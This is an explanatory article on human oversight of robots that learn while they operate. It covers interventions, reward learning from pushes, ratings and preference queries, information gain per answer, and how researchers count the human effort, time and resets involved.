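# Human oversight of robots that learn while they operate: interventions, effort and failed early trials

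## What does it mean for a robot to learn its objective while it operates?

Some robots keep learning after they start work. A person nearby corrects them, rates them, answers their questions or takes over the controls, and a learning program uses each of these to change what the robot does next. Researchers use this approach for jobs that are hard to program by hand and vary too much for a fixed set of recorded examples to cover, such as fitting computer parts together or carrying a full cup across a room.

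One robot arm at the University of California, Berkeley, learned in this way to push a memory card into its slot on a computer motherboard. The arm began each attempt with the card already in its gripper. It had to line the card up with narrow openings at both ends of the slot and then press down. The card tilted in the gripper if the arm pressed slightly too hard, and did not go in if it pressed too lightly. An operator watched with a hand on a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller that steers the arm in three dimensions, and mostly left the arm alone. When the arm got stuck or strayed somewhere it could not recover from, the operator took over, steered it out of trouble and let go again. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that, after an hour and a half of practice, the arm inserted the card in all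 100 test attempts.

The arm's *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the arm senses, here camera images and the state of its joints and gripper, to what it does. A *trial* is one attempt at the task. Each trial must be followed by a *reset*, which returns the arm and the card to a starting state; the Berkeley team scripted that motion for some tasks and did it by hand for others. *Demonstrations* are complete performances of the task by a person, and an operator gave 20 to 30 of them by remote control before practice began. An *intervention* occurs when the person takes control from the robot or blocks its action, and a *correction* is the action the person supplies instead.

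The *objective*, or reward function, is the rule that scores outcomes or actions. In *reinforcement learning*, a robot tries actions and shifts towards those that raise its score. In *imitation learning*, it copies the actions a person took and needs no score. The memory-card arm used reinforcement learning, but half of every batch of training data came from a store of human demonstrations and corrections. The other half came from a record of everything that happened during practice.

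### What the robot takes from the person

Researchers use the term "human-in-the-loop learning" for robots that learn different things. Some learn the objective itself. Some learn to detect success and then practise until they achieve it. Others learn only how to behave, without anyone writing down the objective.

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, built a clear case of learning the objective. Their arm carried a cup with a deliberately wrong objective, so that it let the cup tip, held it too high above the table or passed it over a laptop. A conventional arm gives way when someone pushes it and then returns to its planned path, and the person has to push again. Theirs treated the push as evidence about what the person wanted. They wrote the reward as

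r = θ·φ − λ‖u‖²

where φ is a list of measurable features of the motion, such as the tilt of the cup and its height above the table. θ is the list of weights that the person puts on those features, and the robot cannot observe it. The last term treats the force u that the person applies as a cost. The arm starts with a guess at θ. When a push bends the planned path, the program shifts the guess towards weights that would favour the bent path and replans the rest of the motion. Ten people tried both arms, and on all three tasks they spent less force and less time correcting the one that learned. The researchers had to choose the "true" objective and show it to the participants, because they had no way of reading it off them. The attraction of this approach is that an objective carries over: an arm that has learned to stay low over one table will stay low over the next.

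A robot can also learn its objective through *queries*, in which it usually shows a person two motions and asks which is better. In the user study for *CRED* (2026), 25 people answered six queries per task, and the researchers then ran the inferred reward functions on physical robots. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) used ten queries per task and updated the reward estimate after every answer, so each new query depended on the earlier answers.

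TAMER, introduced earlier in Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), learns from live human ratings. A trainer watches a program and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The program fits a model to predict those key presses and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Knox and Stone wanted to spare real-world learners the hundreds of failed trials that learning without a trainer would take, though they tested the idea in computer simulations, not on a robot. Nine people trained Tetris programs that cleared about 66 lines a game by their third game. The best programs without a trainer eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines a game, after thousands of games. *Deep TAMER* (2017) applied the method to a bowling video game, where every agent matched or beat its trainer's score after 15 minutes of training. A TAMER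 model is something between an objective and a policy, because the program seeks approval for its next action rather than the highest total approval over the whole task.

Rating or comparing a robot's performances requires little of a person, who has to be able to judge the task but not to do it. Welte and Rayyes (2025) point out in their survey, *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, that this feedback conveys little about what the robot should do instead, so the robot has to explore more by itself.

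The memory-card arm learned a narrower objective than a person's preferences, namely whether the task was complete. Before practice, Luo and colleagues typically spent about five minutes per task steering the robot by remote control to collect some 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. They trained a classifier to tell the two apart, generally with more than 95% accuracy. During practice, the classifier granted a reward when the task was complete and nothing otherwise. The operator's corrections changed the policy but not the classifier. The reward did not depend on how the card got into the slot, except that finishing sooner counted for slightly more. Any error in the classifier also becomes an error in what the arm practises, so the team collected extra examples where the classifier went wrong.

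When a robot learns only behaviour, the objective stays implicit in the corrections. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) had an operator watch a robot at work, stored what both of them did, and repeatedly retrained the policy to copy those actions, giving some more weight than others. Corrections got more weight than the robot's ordinary actions. The robot's actions just before a takeover got less, since the person had presumably stepped in because they were going badly. The team reported a 27% gain in success rate on real hardware over the best earlier methods.

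The same kind of correction can produce robots that perform very differently, depending on which of these routes uses it. Luo and colleagues also trained a copying policy on the memory-card task, with as many trials as the reinforcement learner and a comparable number of interventions, and it succeeded in 29% of tests. They argue that the copying policy inherits the person's inconsistencies, while the reinforcement learner also explores and learns from its own errors. The comparison comes from the team that built the reinforcement learner, and the gap was far smaller on the easier task of pressing a cable into a clip, where the copying policy succeeded in 95% of tests and the reinforcement learner in 100%.

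A robot can copy a correction or use it to estimate what the person values. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turned 876 corrections from 120 people into comparisons. Some ranked the corrected path above the path it replaced. Others ranked moments in the robot's motion before the takeover, for instance by assuming that the motion got steadily worse until the person stepped in. The first kind was better for inferring the person's goal, while the second kind predicted corrections well.

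### The two jobs of an intervention

An intervention stops something from going wrong now and produces data that should make later interventions unnecessary. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) illustrates both effects in a simulated grid, where an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 200 for entering a lava pit. When the agent chooses a step into the lava, the overseer blocks the step, leaves the agent where it was and gives it a penalty at least as large as the real one. The agent never falls in, and it becomes less likely to try again. The overseer in these experiments was a program standing in for a human, because a real person checking every step could have slowed training unacceptably.

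Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later took a similar approach with a physical robot hand in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*. Their operator followed a fixed rule of pressing a pedal to take over only when the hand was about to drop the object or leave its workspace, and releasing it once the danger had passed. They used the pedal record to train a model to predict takeovers one time step ahead, and penalized the policy for actions that made a takeover likely. On a drawer-pulling task, the *intervention rate*, the share of time steps under human control, ended at 1.8%, compared with 11.3% for a version without the predictive model. This result comes from one training run with one operator, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

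Yin and colleagues kept the predictor out of the reward because, they argued, it forecasts an operator's habits and not the cost of the task. Welte and Rayyes describe methods that take the opposite approach. These methods use only the fact that a person stepped in, and train the robot to make that less likely. A clumsy correction does no harm because the robot never copies it. But the robot's objective is now to avoid interventions, which matches what the person wants only to the extent that the person steps in at the right moments.

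Protecting the robot and teaching it can also require different interventions. An operator who cared only about protection would step in early and stay in control, but Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the arm explore. They advise against repeatedly completing the task for the robot, because the learning program then overestimates how well things are going and training can become unstable.

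A robot that learns while it operates therefore needs oversight as well as training. The operator is a safeguard as well as a source of data, so somebody has to judge when the robot is fit to run alone, even once there is enough data. In some systems the robot, not the person, decides when to hand over control. Success during training is a poor guide to whether the robot can run alone, because the operator rescued some of the trials. Yin and colleagues therefore tested their finished policies with the pedal disabled. The operator kept an emergency stop but could not otherwise help, and every drop or timeout counted as a failure.

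### Adding up the cost

Whether an operator's attention is worth paying for depends on what it saves. A simple sum puts the costs in one unit, minutes of human time:

C = W + n·h + f·(r + d)

W is the time a person spends watching without acting. The person intervenes n times, and each intervention takes time h. The robot fails f trials. Each failed trial does damage d, converted into minutes at whatever rate the robot's owner thinks right, and needs a reset that takes time r. For a robot that learns from queries, n can stand for the number of answers and h for the time each one takes, and W may be close to zero.

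In an invented example, Robot X runs 100 trials with nobody watching and fails 60 of them. Robot Y learns the same task under supervision for 60 minutes, including 30 corrections of ten seconds each, and fails five times. A reset takes one minute for either robot.

| Invented example | Robot X, unwatched | Robot Y, supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Watching (W) | 0 | 55 min |
| Interventions (n·h) | 0 | 5 min |
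| Resets (f·r) | 60 min | 5 min |
| Damage (f·d) | 60d | 5d |
| Total (C) | 60 min + 60d | 65 min + 5d |

If failures do no damage, leaving the robot alone takes five fewer minutes of human time than supervising it. But supervision prevents 55 failures, so it is worthwhile if each failure would do damage equivalent to more than 5/55 of a minute, or about 5.5 seconds, of human time. Almost any real breakage would exceed that.

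The answer changes a lot with the inputs. If a reset took 30 seconds, the threshold would rise to about 35 seconds of damage per failure. If a reset took two minutes, supervision would take less time overall even if failures caused no damage. If the same hour of supervision prevented only 20 failures, the threshold would be two minutes of damage per failure. The example assumes that both robots end up equally good at the task.

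The time a person spends watching the robot is the easiest part of human effort to leave out. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), a trained operator took control when failure was imminent but still recoverable. Human control covered roughly 15–20% of the recorded steps early in training and 0–3% near the end. The operator therefore only watched for at least four fifths of the steps, and a count of interventions would miss most of the human time. Liu (2026) argues in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that the need for constant attention limits how long and how widely such training can run, because people tire and cost money.

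Resets vary more than a single r suggests. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) ran a low-cost arm with two policies that undo each other's work, so that an ordinary trial needs no human reset. They logged the time, joint travel and human interventions for every attempt, and compared a fixed limit on retries with another way of choosing what to practise. Most of the extra human time under the retry limit came from cubes that the arm had knocked out of its reach. A failure takes almost no human time unless the robot cannot undo it, in which case a person has to walk over and intervene.

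Vats, Zhao and colleagues (2025) do similar accounting in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*. They assign a penalty to teaching the robot a skill, asking for a preference, handing the task to the person and failing. Their planner then looks for the mix with the lowest total penalty over a whole sequence of tasks. Its total was 12–20% lower than that of the best rival method in simulation and 23% lower on a physical conveyor. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) instead measured successful work per unit of human time.

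*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends a cost per success that includes a share of the robot's training cost. C leaves out computing, robot hours and human work before practice starts. For the memory-card arm, the missing human time is small. People spent about five minutes collecting examples for the classifier and another three to five minutes giving demonstrations, at roughly ten seconds each, before an hour and a half with an operator at the controls.

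## How many answers does a robot need to learn an objective?

When a robot learns from queries, most of the human time goes into answering them. Published counts range from six to more than 5,000 answers. The number depends mainly on how much prior knowledge the robot starts with and how easily a person can tell apart the two motions in each query.

### From a choice to an objective

Take an arm that carries coffee across a table with a laptop on it. As with the arm that learned from pushes, the program assumes that the person scores a motion by a weighted sum of features that a researcher has picked, and it has to work out the weights θ:

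R(ξ) = θ·Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

Here ξ is one complete motion and Φ(ξ) lists its features, added up from start to finish.

Suppose there are only two features, seconds spent above the laptop and seconds of delay, and only two candidate objectives. A cautious person subtracts 2 points for each second above the laptop and 0.6 for each second of delay. A hurried person subtracts 0.6 for each second above the laptop and 2 for each second of delay. The robot shows motion A, which goes round the laptop and takes a second longer, and motion B, which spends a second above it. The cautious person scores A at −0.6 and B at −2, while the hurried person scores A at −2 and B at −0.6.

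People do not always choose the motion they would score higher. Most of this research handles that with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

The probability of choosing each motion depends only on the gap between the two scores. With no gap, the person picks each motion half the time. With a gap of 1.4 points, the person picks the better motion 80% of the time, and with a gap of 3 points, 95% of the time. So the cautious person picks A with probability 80%, and the hurried person picks it with probability 20%.

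After each answer, the program multiplies the probability of each candidate objective by the chance that a person with that objective would have given that answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If each candidate starts at 50% and the person picks A, the cautious objective gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the hurried one gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which rescale to 80% and 20%. A second A raises the probability of the cautious objective to 94%, and a third raises it to 98.5%. A B cancels an earlier A, so the answers A, A, B give 80%, the same as a single A.

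In real systems, the weights can take any value in a continuous range. The programs in *CRED* and *Asking Smarter Questions* both keep a large random sample of possible weights and use the same rule to determine which remain plausible.

### What one answer is worth

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, as H = −Σ p log₂ p. Two equally likely objectives give 1 bit of uncertainty, and a belief of 80% to 20% gives 0.72 bits. The first answer therefore removed 0.28 bits of uncertainty, the most that a two-way question can remove when the person is right 80% of the time. Picking one objective out of 1,000 equally likely ones takes about 10 bits, so it needs at least 10 answers from a person who is always right, or at least about 36 from one who is right 80% of the time.

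The program can estimate the value of a query before asking it:

expected gain = H(θ) − E[H(θ | answer)]

For every pair of motions it could show, the program calculates how uncertain it would be about the objective after each possible answer, averages over the answers it expects, and asks about the pair with the largest expected drop in uncertainty. This drop equals the program's uncertainty about the person's answer minus the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the objective were known. The rule therefore tends to pick questions that people find easy. If two motions are almost identical, the program cannot predict the answer, but the person is guessing too, so the drop is close to zero. The drop is large when the candidate objectives imply different answers and a person holding any one of them would be sure which to give.

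A robot that is still learning how to move cannot produce such pairs. Early on, the robot flails in both motions and delivers the coffee in neither. Suppose two of these motions differ by only a seventh of a second in time above the laptop and by the same amount in delay. Their scores then differ by 0.2 points instead of 1.4, so the person picks the better motion only 55% of the time, and the answer gives about 0.007 bits, roughly a fortieth as much as before.

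The table below shows how many answers the robot needs for the same two candidates. Since wrong answers cancel right ones, answers favoring one candidate must outnumber those favoring the other by a certain margin.

| How often the person is right | Bits per answer | Lead needed to be at least 98% sure | Answers needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.007 | 20 | 193 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 10 | 48 |
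| 70% | 0.12 | 5 | 12 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 3 | 5 |
| 95% | 0.71 | 2 | 2 |

So nearly 200 early answers can teach the robot no more than five later ones, although each takes the person just as long. These figures also assume that the program uses the correct error rate for the answers. If it assumes that 80% of answers are correct when only 55% are, three agreeing answers will lead it to assign a 98.5% probability to an objective that is right only about 65% of the time.

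### Learning what to do and how to do it

An early experiment on a physical robot needed very few answers because it used ratings instead of rankings. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) pointed out that ranking two attempts conveys at most one bit, whereas psychologists had estimated that people can convey 1.6 to 3.9 bits when they judge something along one dimension. Ratings are noisy, so the program estimated the noise along with the objective.

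The robot, an arm with a five-fingered hand, had to pick up a small cardboard box filled with metal bars without seeing it. It made 150 grasps in each of three runs, and an expert could rate a grasp anywhere from −1000 to 1000. The program predicted the expert's rating of each grasp from the forces at the fingertips, and it asked for a rating only when its uncertainty was well above the noise in the ratings. The first run took six ratings and the second took twelve. In the third, a thumb joint failed partway through, so the hand could no longer repeat its good grasps and had to find another way to hold the box. That run took 27 ratings. All three runs ended with a firm grasp that kept the box in its intended orientation. When the team instead used a hand-written reward formula that aimed for a certain total force, the robot learned to lift the box but not to keep it in that orientation.

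The reward from the first run also worked for a wooden pestle. The hand learned to grasp it without any new ratings, because similar fingertip forces produced a good grasp on both objects.

The hand still had to make 150 grasps, even though the program asked for only six ratings. If the program had asked only about the first, clumsy grasps, it would have learned the objective without a rating of a good one, so Daniel and colleagues let it keep asking as the grasps improved.

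Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) returned to comparisons in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, using a simulated self-driving car. They reasoned that people have trouble putting a number on a driving manoeuvre. Their program generated both motions in each comparison, within the physics of the car, instead of picking them from recordings. It treated the possible weights in the objective as a region of space and chose the query that would eliminate the most of that region. This reached the desired objective faster than choosing queries passively or without generating new motions, and the team followed up with a study on real people. *CRED* and *Asking Smarter Questions* also use a weighted sum and actively choose queries, but they choose by expected information gain.

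*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the hand-chosen features with a neural network that assigned a reward to each moment of behaviour. The program added up these rewards over a clip, and the Bradley-Terry formula related the totals to people's choices between clips. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to answer. With 700 answers, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks, even though the ordinary learner had the true reward. On Atari games, 5,500 answers gave mixed results. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, which one of the researchers gave in less than an hour.

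Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. Under that assumption, no answer could provide more than 0.71 bits of information. On the robot tasks, they drew 175 of the 700 comparisons from an untrained policy. By the arithmetic above, the program may have learned little from these, but the team did not measure their value separately.

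The researchers tested asking all the questions at the start, and the results were poor. The program learned an objective that fitted early behaviour but missed part of what mattered later. In the video game Pong, one agent trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. Early answers are therefore worth less, but postponing the questions is not enough. People need to keep answering questions as the robot's behaviour changes.

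In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) addressed the uninformative early queries by having their simulated robots explore before the program asked for any comparisons. The program rewarded a robot for reaching states far from those it had already visited, so that it developed varied, coherent behaviour. Whenever the estimated objective changed, the program rescored all the robot's past experience so that it could keep learning from old trials.

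With 1,400 answers, PEBBLE matched a learner that had the true reward on three walking and running tasks. A version of Christiano and colleagues' method did not, even with up to 2,100. Those answers came from a script that consulted the true reward and never got tired or confused. For some new behaviours, Lee and colleagues answered the questions themselves, and they taught the one-legged robot a backflip with 50 answers, where Christiano and colleagues had used 900. The two teams used different learning algorithms and different people to answer, so the difference cannot all be attributed to exploration. When Lee and colleagues removed exploration in a separate test on a four-legged robot, the robot learned more slowly and ended up performing worse.

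Exploration in a simulator requires only computing time. A physical arm that seeks out unfamiliar states will knock things over, and somebody has to put them back. On hardware, using exploration to reduce the number of answers needed could therefore lead to more failed trials and resets. Lee and colleagues ran no experiment that would show how many more.

### When each query is a walk

The effort needed to answer a query also depends on how the person experiences the options. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) tuned a motorized exoskeleton to find the gait that its wearer found most comfortable. The exoskeleton lets people with impaired legs walk without crutches. A wearer cannot judge comfort from a video clip, so they have to walk in the machine to try each new gait.

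Using two new walks for each answer would have been wasteful, so after each walk the program asked whether the wearer liked it more or less than the previous one. Every walk after the first therefore produced a comparison. Wearers could also suggest a change, such as a longer step, and the program recorded this as a preference for the suggested gait over the one they had just tried. The researchers could give these suggestions less weight than direct comparisons. In simulations with 150 trials each, suggestions always sped up learning, and learning was slowest when the program compared only pairs of new walks.

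The program also used each answer to update its estimates for gaits other than the two being compared. It was built on the assumption that a wearer would feel much the same about similar step lengths, so a preference for one length raised the estimates for those close to it. In the experiment on step length, three people completed 20 trials each and then ranked three gaits without knowing which was which. Their best step lengths were similar but not identical. The experiment showed that the procedure runs on a real machine, but three people are too few to establish how many walks a typical patient would need.

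Step length is only one gait setting, and six settings with ten values each would give a million possible gaits. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) kept the search manageable by having the program explore along one line through this space at a time. They tested the method in simulation and with people, and found that wearers valued different things in a gait.

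### Six answers, or ten

*CRED* used six answers per task and *Asking Smarter Questions* used ten, far fewer than Christiano and colleagues or PEBBLE used. These 2026 studies needed fewer answers largely because their robots already had a way to produce competent motions and only had to learn the objective's weights.

The program in *CRED* draws several sets of weights from its current belief, keeps those that differ most from one another, and plans the best motion for each. It then shows the person the pair of motions with the highest expected gain. Because each motion is planned for a particular set of weights, the person compares two sensible motions. The program can also alter the imagined scene, such as by moving objects on the table or replacing grass with gravel on a delivery route, if the change would reveal a difference between candidate objectives.

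The researchers told their 25 participants to prefer motions that did not pass over electronics in the tabletop task, and routes that avoided asphalt in the delivery task. Because the researchers had fixed the intended weights in advance, they could measure the correlation between the learned objective's scores and the correct ones, where 1 would be perfect.

| Way of producing queries | Tabletop, median correlation | Delivery, median correlation |
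|---|---|---|
| *CRED* | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random motions in random scenes | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Motions from the current best guess, after Christiano and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The tabletop difference between 0.97 and 0.75 was not statistically significant, but the other differences in *CRED*'s favour were. Six answers were too few for the delivery task, where *CRED* needed around 16 queries with simulated users, compared with about ten on the tabletop.

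Random motions did well on the delivery task in simulation, matching *CRED* in some comparisons. But people found them harder to tell apart, rating their ease of comparison at a median of 4.5 out of 7, against 6 for *CRED*. A script that answers from the true reward can compare two aimless motions as easily as two sensible routes. Query counts based only on scripted answers, including PEBBLE's 1,400, may therefore underestimate how many answers a robot would need from real people.

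*Asking Smarter Questions* deals with a robot that starts from demonstrations in which the teacher neglected something. Someone showing an arm how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright and away from the laptop but pay no attention to how close it passes to a person. A program that assumes the demonstrations reflect everything the teacher cares about can assign high confidence to the wrong weight, and its first queries are then used to correct that mistake. In the two-candidate example, a robot that starts with a 1.5% belief in the true objective needs three more correct answers than wrong ones to get back to 50%.

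The researchers kept what the demonstrations had taught the robot about the well-covered features and discarded what the demonstrations implied about the neglected one. They also pushed the weights of irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table, towards zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty was then about the neglected feature, so the information-gain rule picked pairs of motions that differed in it. In some conditions, the robot also told people which feature was uncertain and asked them to focus on it.

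Twelve people tried the old and new starting beliefs, each with and without the explanation. The new belief and the explanation each improved the learned objective by about the same amount, and the two together improved it more. The effects were large for such a small group. But the flawed demonstrations came from a simulated teacher, and the program was told which feature that teacher had neglected. A robot in use would have to identify the neglected feature itself. When the program did this in simulation, the new belief still beat the standard method, by 13% after five queries and 11% after ten.

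In simulation, when only one feature was missing, the benefit of explanations peaked after a few queries and then declined. When someone attends only to the distance from the laptop, the robot learns that distance matters, but not how much it matters compared with keeping the cup upright. One participant was also unsure how much priority to give the feature over everything else.

### Showing people bad motions

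Participants in *Asking Smarter Questions* watched simulated arms side by side on a screen. The most informative pair of motions may include one that swings hot coffee close to somebody's face, so a physical arm would need a filter to block dangerous motions. But with a filter, people see only acceptable behaviour, which the researchers argue biases what the robot learns.

In the choice formula, a feature can influence an answer only if the two motions differ in it. If a filter keeps every motion at least 30 centimetres from a person, no comparison can reveal what people think of a distance of 5 centimetres. The program has to extrapolate, and it may give distance very little weight.

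*Asking Smarter Questions* relies on evidence from Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, who tested three general-purpose models that watch a video of a robot and score how well it is doing. The models ranked pairs of real robot attempts in the same order as human evaluators 72–77% of the time on simple picking and placing, and 52–62% of the time on tool use. Guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot knocked a lid into a bowl after being told not to touch the bowl, and all three models kept raising its score because the lid was getting closer to the table. Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of real failures in the training data. When they gave one of the models videos of failed attempts as examples, its rankings moved closer to people's.

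The evidence for the safety filter's effect is indirect, because these models learned from large video collections that left out failures rather than from a few comparisons restricted by a safety filter. How much the bias matters also depends on what the robot does afterwards. Tucker and colleagues' exoskeleton drew its gaits from a library computed in advance to be stable. Its wearers never compared a stable gait with a fall, but that did no harm as long as the exoskeleton kept choosing from the same library. A robot that later plans motions outside such a library lacks this protection.

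Simulated queries avoid both the danger and the need for the filter, and they let the robot learn without failed trials or resets. But someone has to build a model of the scene, and a wrong objective will still affect how the real robot moves. The researchers ran the final motions on an arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a stand-in for a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the arm still carried the knife substantially closer to it after ten queries with the standard method than with the new one.

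### What the features have to get right

A robot can learn an objective from six or ten answers because a researcher has already chosen the features the objective depends on. In *CRED*'s tabletop study, the objective had four weights, one each for passing over fruit, accessories and electronics, and one for path length. Six answers, at one bit each, can distinguish at most 64 objectives. That can be enough to get four weights roughly right, but it is far too little for a robot to discover from camera images that it should avoid electronics.

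*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) describes a trade-off in learning objectives from demonstrations. A weighted sum of predefined features is rigid, but more flexible objectives need very large amounts of data. The paper's method learns from comparisons and actively chooses its queries so that it needs fewer. It lets the score follow a curve as a feature changes, so it can represent someone who wants a cup neither too high nor too low, which a single weight on height cannot.

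If the list of features omits something the person cares about, more answers will not add it. For example, if the person dislikes noisy motion and noise is not on the list, the program will attribute the person's choices to whatever listed feature happened to differ at the same time, and it may grow more confident with every answer. *Asking Smarter Questions* can correct for a feature that the teacher neglected, but only if that feature was already among its candidates.

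A listed feature can also measure the wrong thing. In the kitchen trials, the researchers defined closeness to the stove as the distance to the centre of the cooktop. The stove was large, so the arm could pass close to its edge and still count as far from the stove.

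## How much effort does each kind of feedback take?

Counting answers ignores how much effort each one takes. Christiano and colleagues' contractors chose between two clips in three to five seconds, while Tucker and colleagues' participants had to walk in an exoskeleton before each answer. To compare a push on a robot's arm with a demonstration or a spoken complaint, researchers need a measure of effort that covers all of them. They use several, and the choice of measure can change which robot appears to require less effort.

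### How researchers measure effort

The simplest measure of effort is the number of interventions, but it counts a brief nudge and a two-minute rescue equally. The intervention rate measures the share of a trial that a person spends in control, so it depends on how long the trial lasts. A ten-second correction is 20% of a 50-second trial but 10% of a 100-second trial, so a slower robot gets a lower rate even though the person does the same work. Switching also takes effort, because at each takeover the person has to work out what has gone wrong and take hold of the controls, however short the correction is.

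In an invented example, two robots each work for an hour with one operator. Robot P needs 12 interventions of 30 seconds each, and Robot Q needs 40 of five seconds each. The operator needs another ten seconds per intervention to get oriented.

| Invented example | Robot P | Robot Q | Less effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 12 | 40 | P |
| Length of each | 30 s | 5 s | Q |
| Intervention rate | 10% | 5.6% | Q |
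| Switches of control | 24 | 80 | P |
| Time in control and getting oriented | 8 min | 10 min | P |
| Total time, if P needs constant watching and Q calls for help | 60 min | 10 min | Q |

Even the last row makes Robot Q look better than it should, because its operator's 50 free minutes come in pieces of about 75 seconds, which are too short for most other work.

In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu and colleagues measured workload by the intervention rate, which they call a simplistic measure. The rate fell from one round of work to the next. But each round ended once the operator's corrections filled a third as many time steps as the original demonstrations, so the amount of correcting stayed the same and the rounds got longer. If the rate fell from 20% to 5%, to use invented figures, the operator would spend four times as long at the controls each round, because they have to watch throughout.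 The robot gets more done in that time, so the effort per finished task may still fall, but the intervention rate alone cannot show whether it does.

The usual measure for queries is seconds per answer. This works well if the person answers at once and the program has the next question ready. It leaves out time spent waiting for a question, and it doesn't distinguish an easy choice from a baffling one that takes just as long.

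Researchers often measure strain with the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire from 1988. After a task, people rate how mentally and physically demanding it was, how rushed they felt, how hard they worked, how frustrated they were and how well they think they did. The average of these ratings is the overall workload score. It doesn't measure time, so two minutes of work and an hour of work can get the same score. People's ratings of their own performance may have little to do with what the robot learned. Fatigue from whatever they did just before the task may also affect their scores.

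Most papers report the feedback but leave out much of the work around it, which includes watching the robot, resets, operator training and labelling, such as labelling examples of success and failure for the memory-card arm's classifier. In one 2026 study with a physical arm, participants gave three practice demonstrations for every six that counted. Many studies cannot report human effort at all because a script gave the feedback. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, cite a review of preference-learning research from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed methods with people other than themselves.

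### Pushing the arm

A push takes little effort because the robot supplies most of the motion and the person supplies only the difference. The study of pushes on a cup-carrying arm, which Losey and colleagues later extended, first appeared in Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*. Their program takes the path the arm had planned, ξ_R, and bends it smoothly around the point where the person pushed. It treats the bent path, ξ_H, as the one the person wanted, and updates the weights in the objective:

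θ_new = θ_old + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

Φ is again the sum of the features along a path, and α sets how far one push moves the weights. Suppose height above the table totals 10 units along the planned path and 7 along the bent one. With α at 0.1, the weight on height falls by 0.3, and the arm replans the rest of its motion lower down. If that is still too high, the person pushes again. The program keeps a single best estimate of the weights instead of a range of plausible ones, so it can update them while the arm is moving.

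Bajcsy and colleagues measured effort as the total force people applied and the time they spent touching the arm during each 15-second motion. Both were lower with the learning arm than with one that returned to its old path after each push, and the learning arm's motion came closer to the intended one. On a seven-point scale for understanding what they wanted, the ten participants gave the learning arm 5.1 and the other arm 1.7. But they did not find the learning arm more predictable. One said that after a hard enough push it would "seem to fall into another mode". People may have to watch a learning arm just as closely as one that doesn't learn, and measuring force and contact time would not capture that effort.

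The participants all had technical backgrounds and knew which path they were supposed to produce. The objective had only two features, the arm's speed and the aspect of its motion that was wrong in that task, so there was little doubt about what a push meant. With more features, pushing the cup down might also bring it nearer to a laptop, and the update would change both weights. A person may also push for a reason that none of the features represents. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), the robot checks whether a push makes sense for any objective it is considering, and learns less from the push if it doesn't. In a user study with a physical arm, this reduced unintended learning.

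### Showing, then choosing

A demonstration provides evidence about every feature at once, but people have trouble steering a robot arm with many joints, and what they show may differ from what they want. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. A comparison avoids both problems but conveys at most one bit of information. The paper's method uses demonstrations to form a rough belief about the objective, then refines it with comparisons.

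In simulation, Bıyık and colleagues measured how many comparisons one demonstration could replace. With one demonstration and ten comparisons, the program learned a driving objective as well as it did from 30 comparisons alone. It needed 35 comparisons alone to match that combination for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with an arm, so the demonstration saved between 10 and 25 comparisons. Three demonstrations worked better than one for landing, but in driving they helped only early on, and with the arm they gave worse results. The researchers explain that good demonstrations are harder to give on the arm, and that several flawed ones made the program more confident in the wrong weights.

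They then asked 15 people to teach a physical arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person taught it once with five demonstrations, steering with a keyboard, and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers had picked these amounts because a simulated teacher did about equally well with either. But participants judged the robot better at the task after the mixed training and preferred that system for future use. Many had struggled with the keyboard, and in many cases the robot trained only on demonstrations did not try to reach the goal. In several cases the learned objective put so much weight on avoiding the block that reaching for the goal no longer raised the robot's score when the block stood closer to the robot than it had in training.

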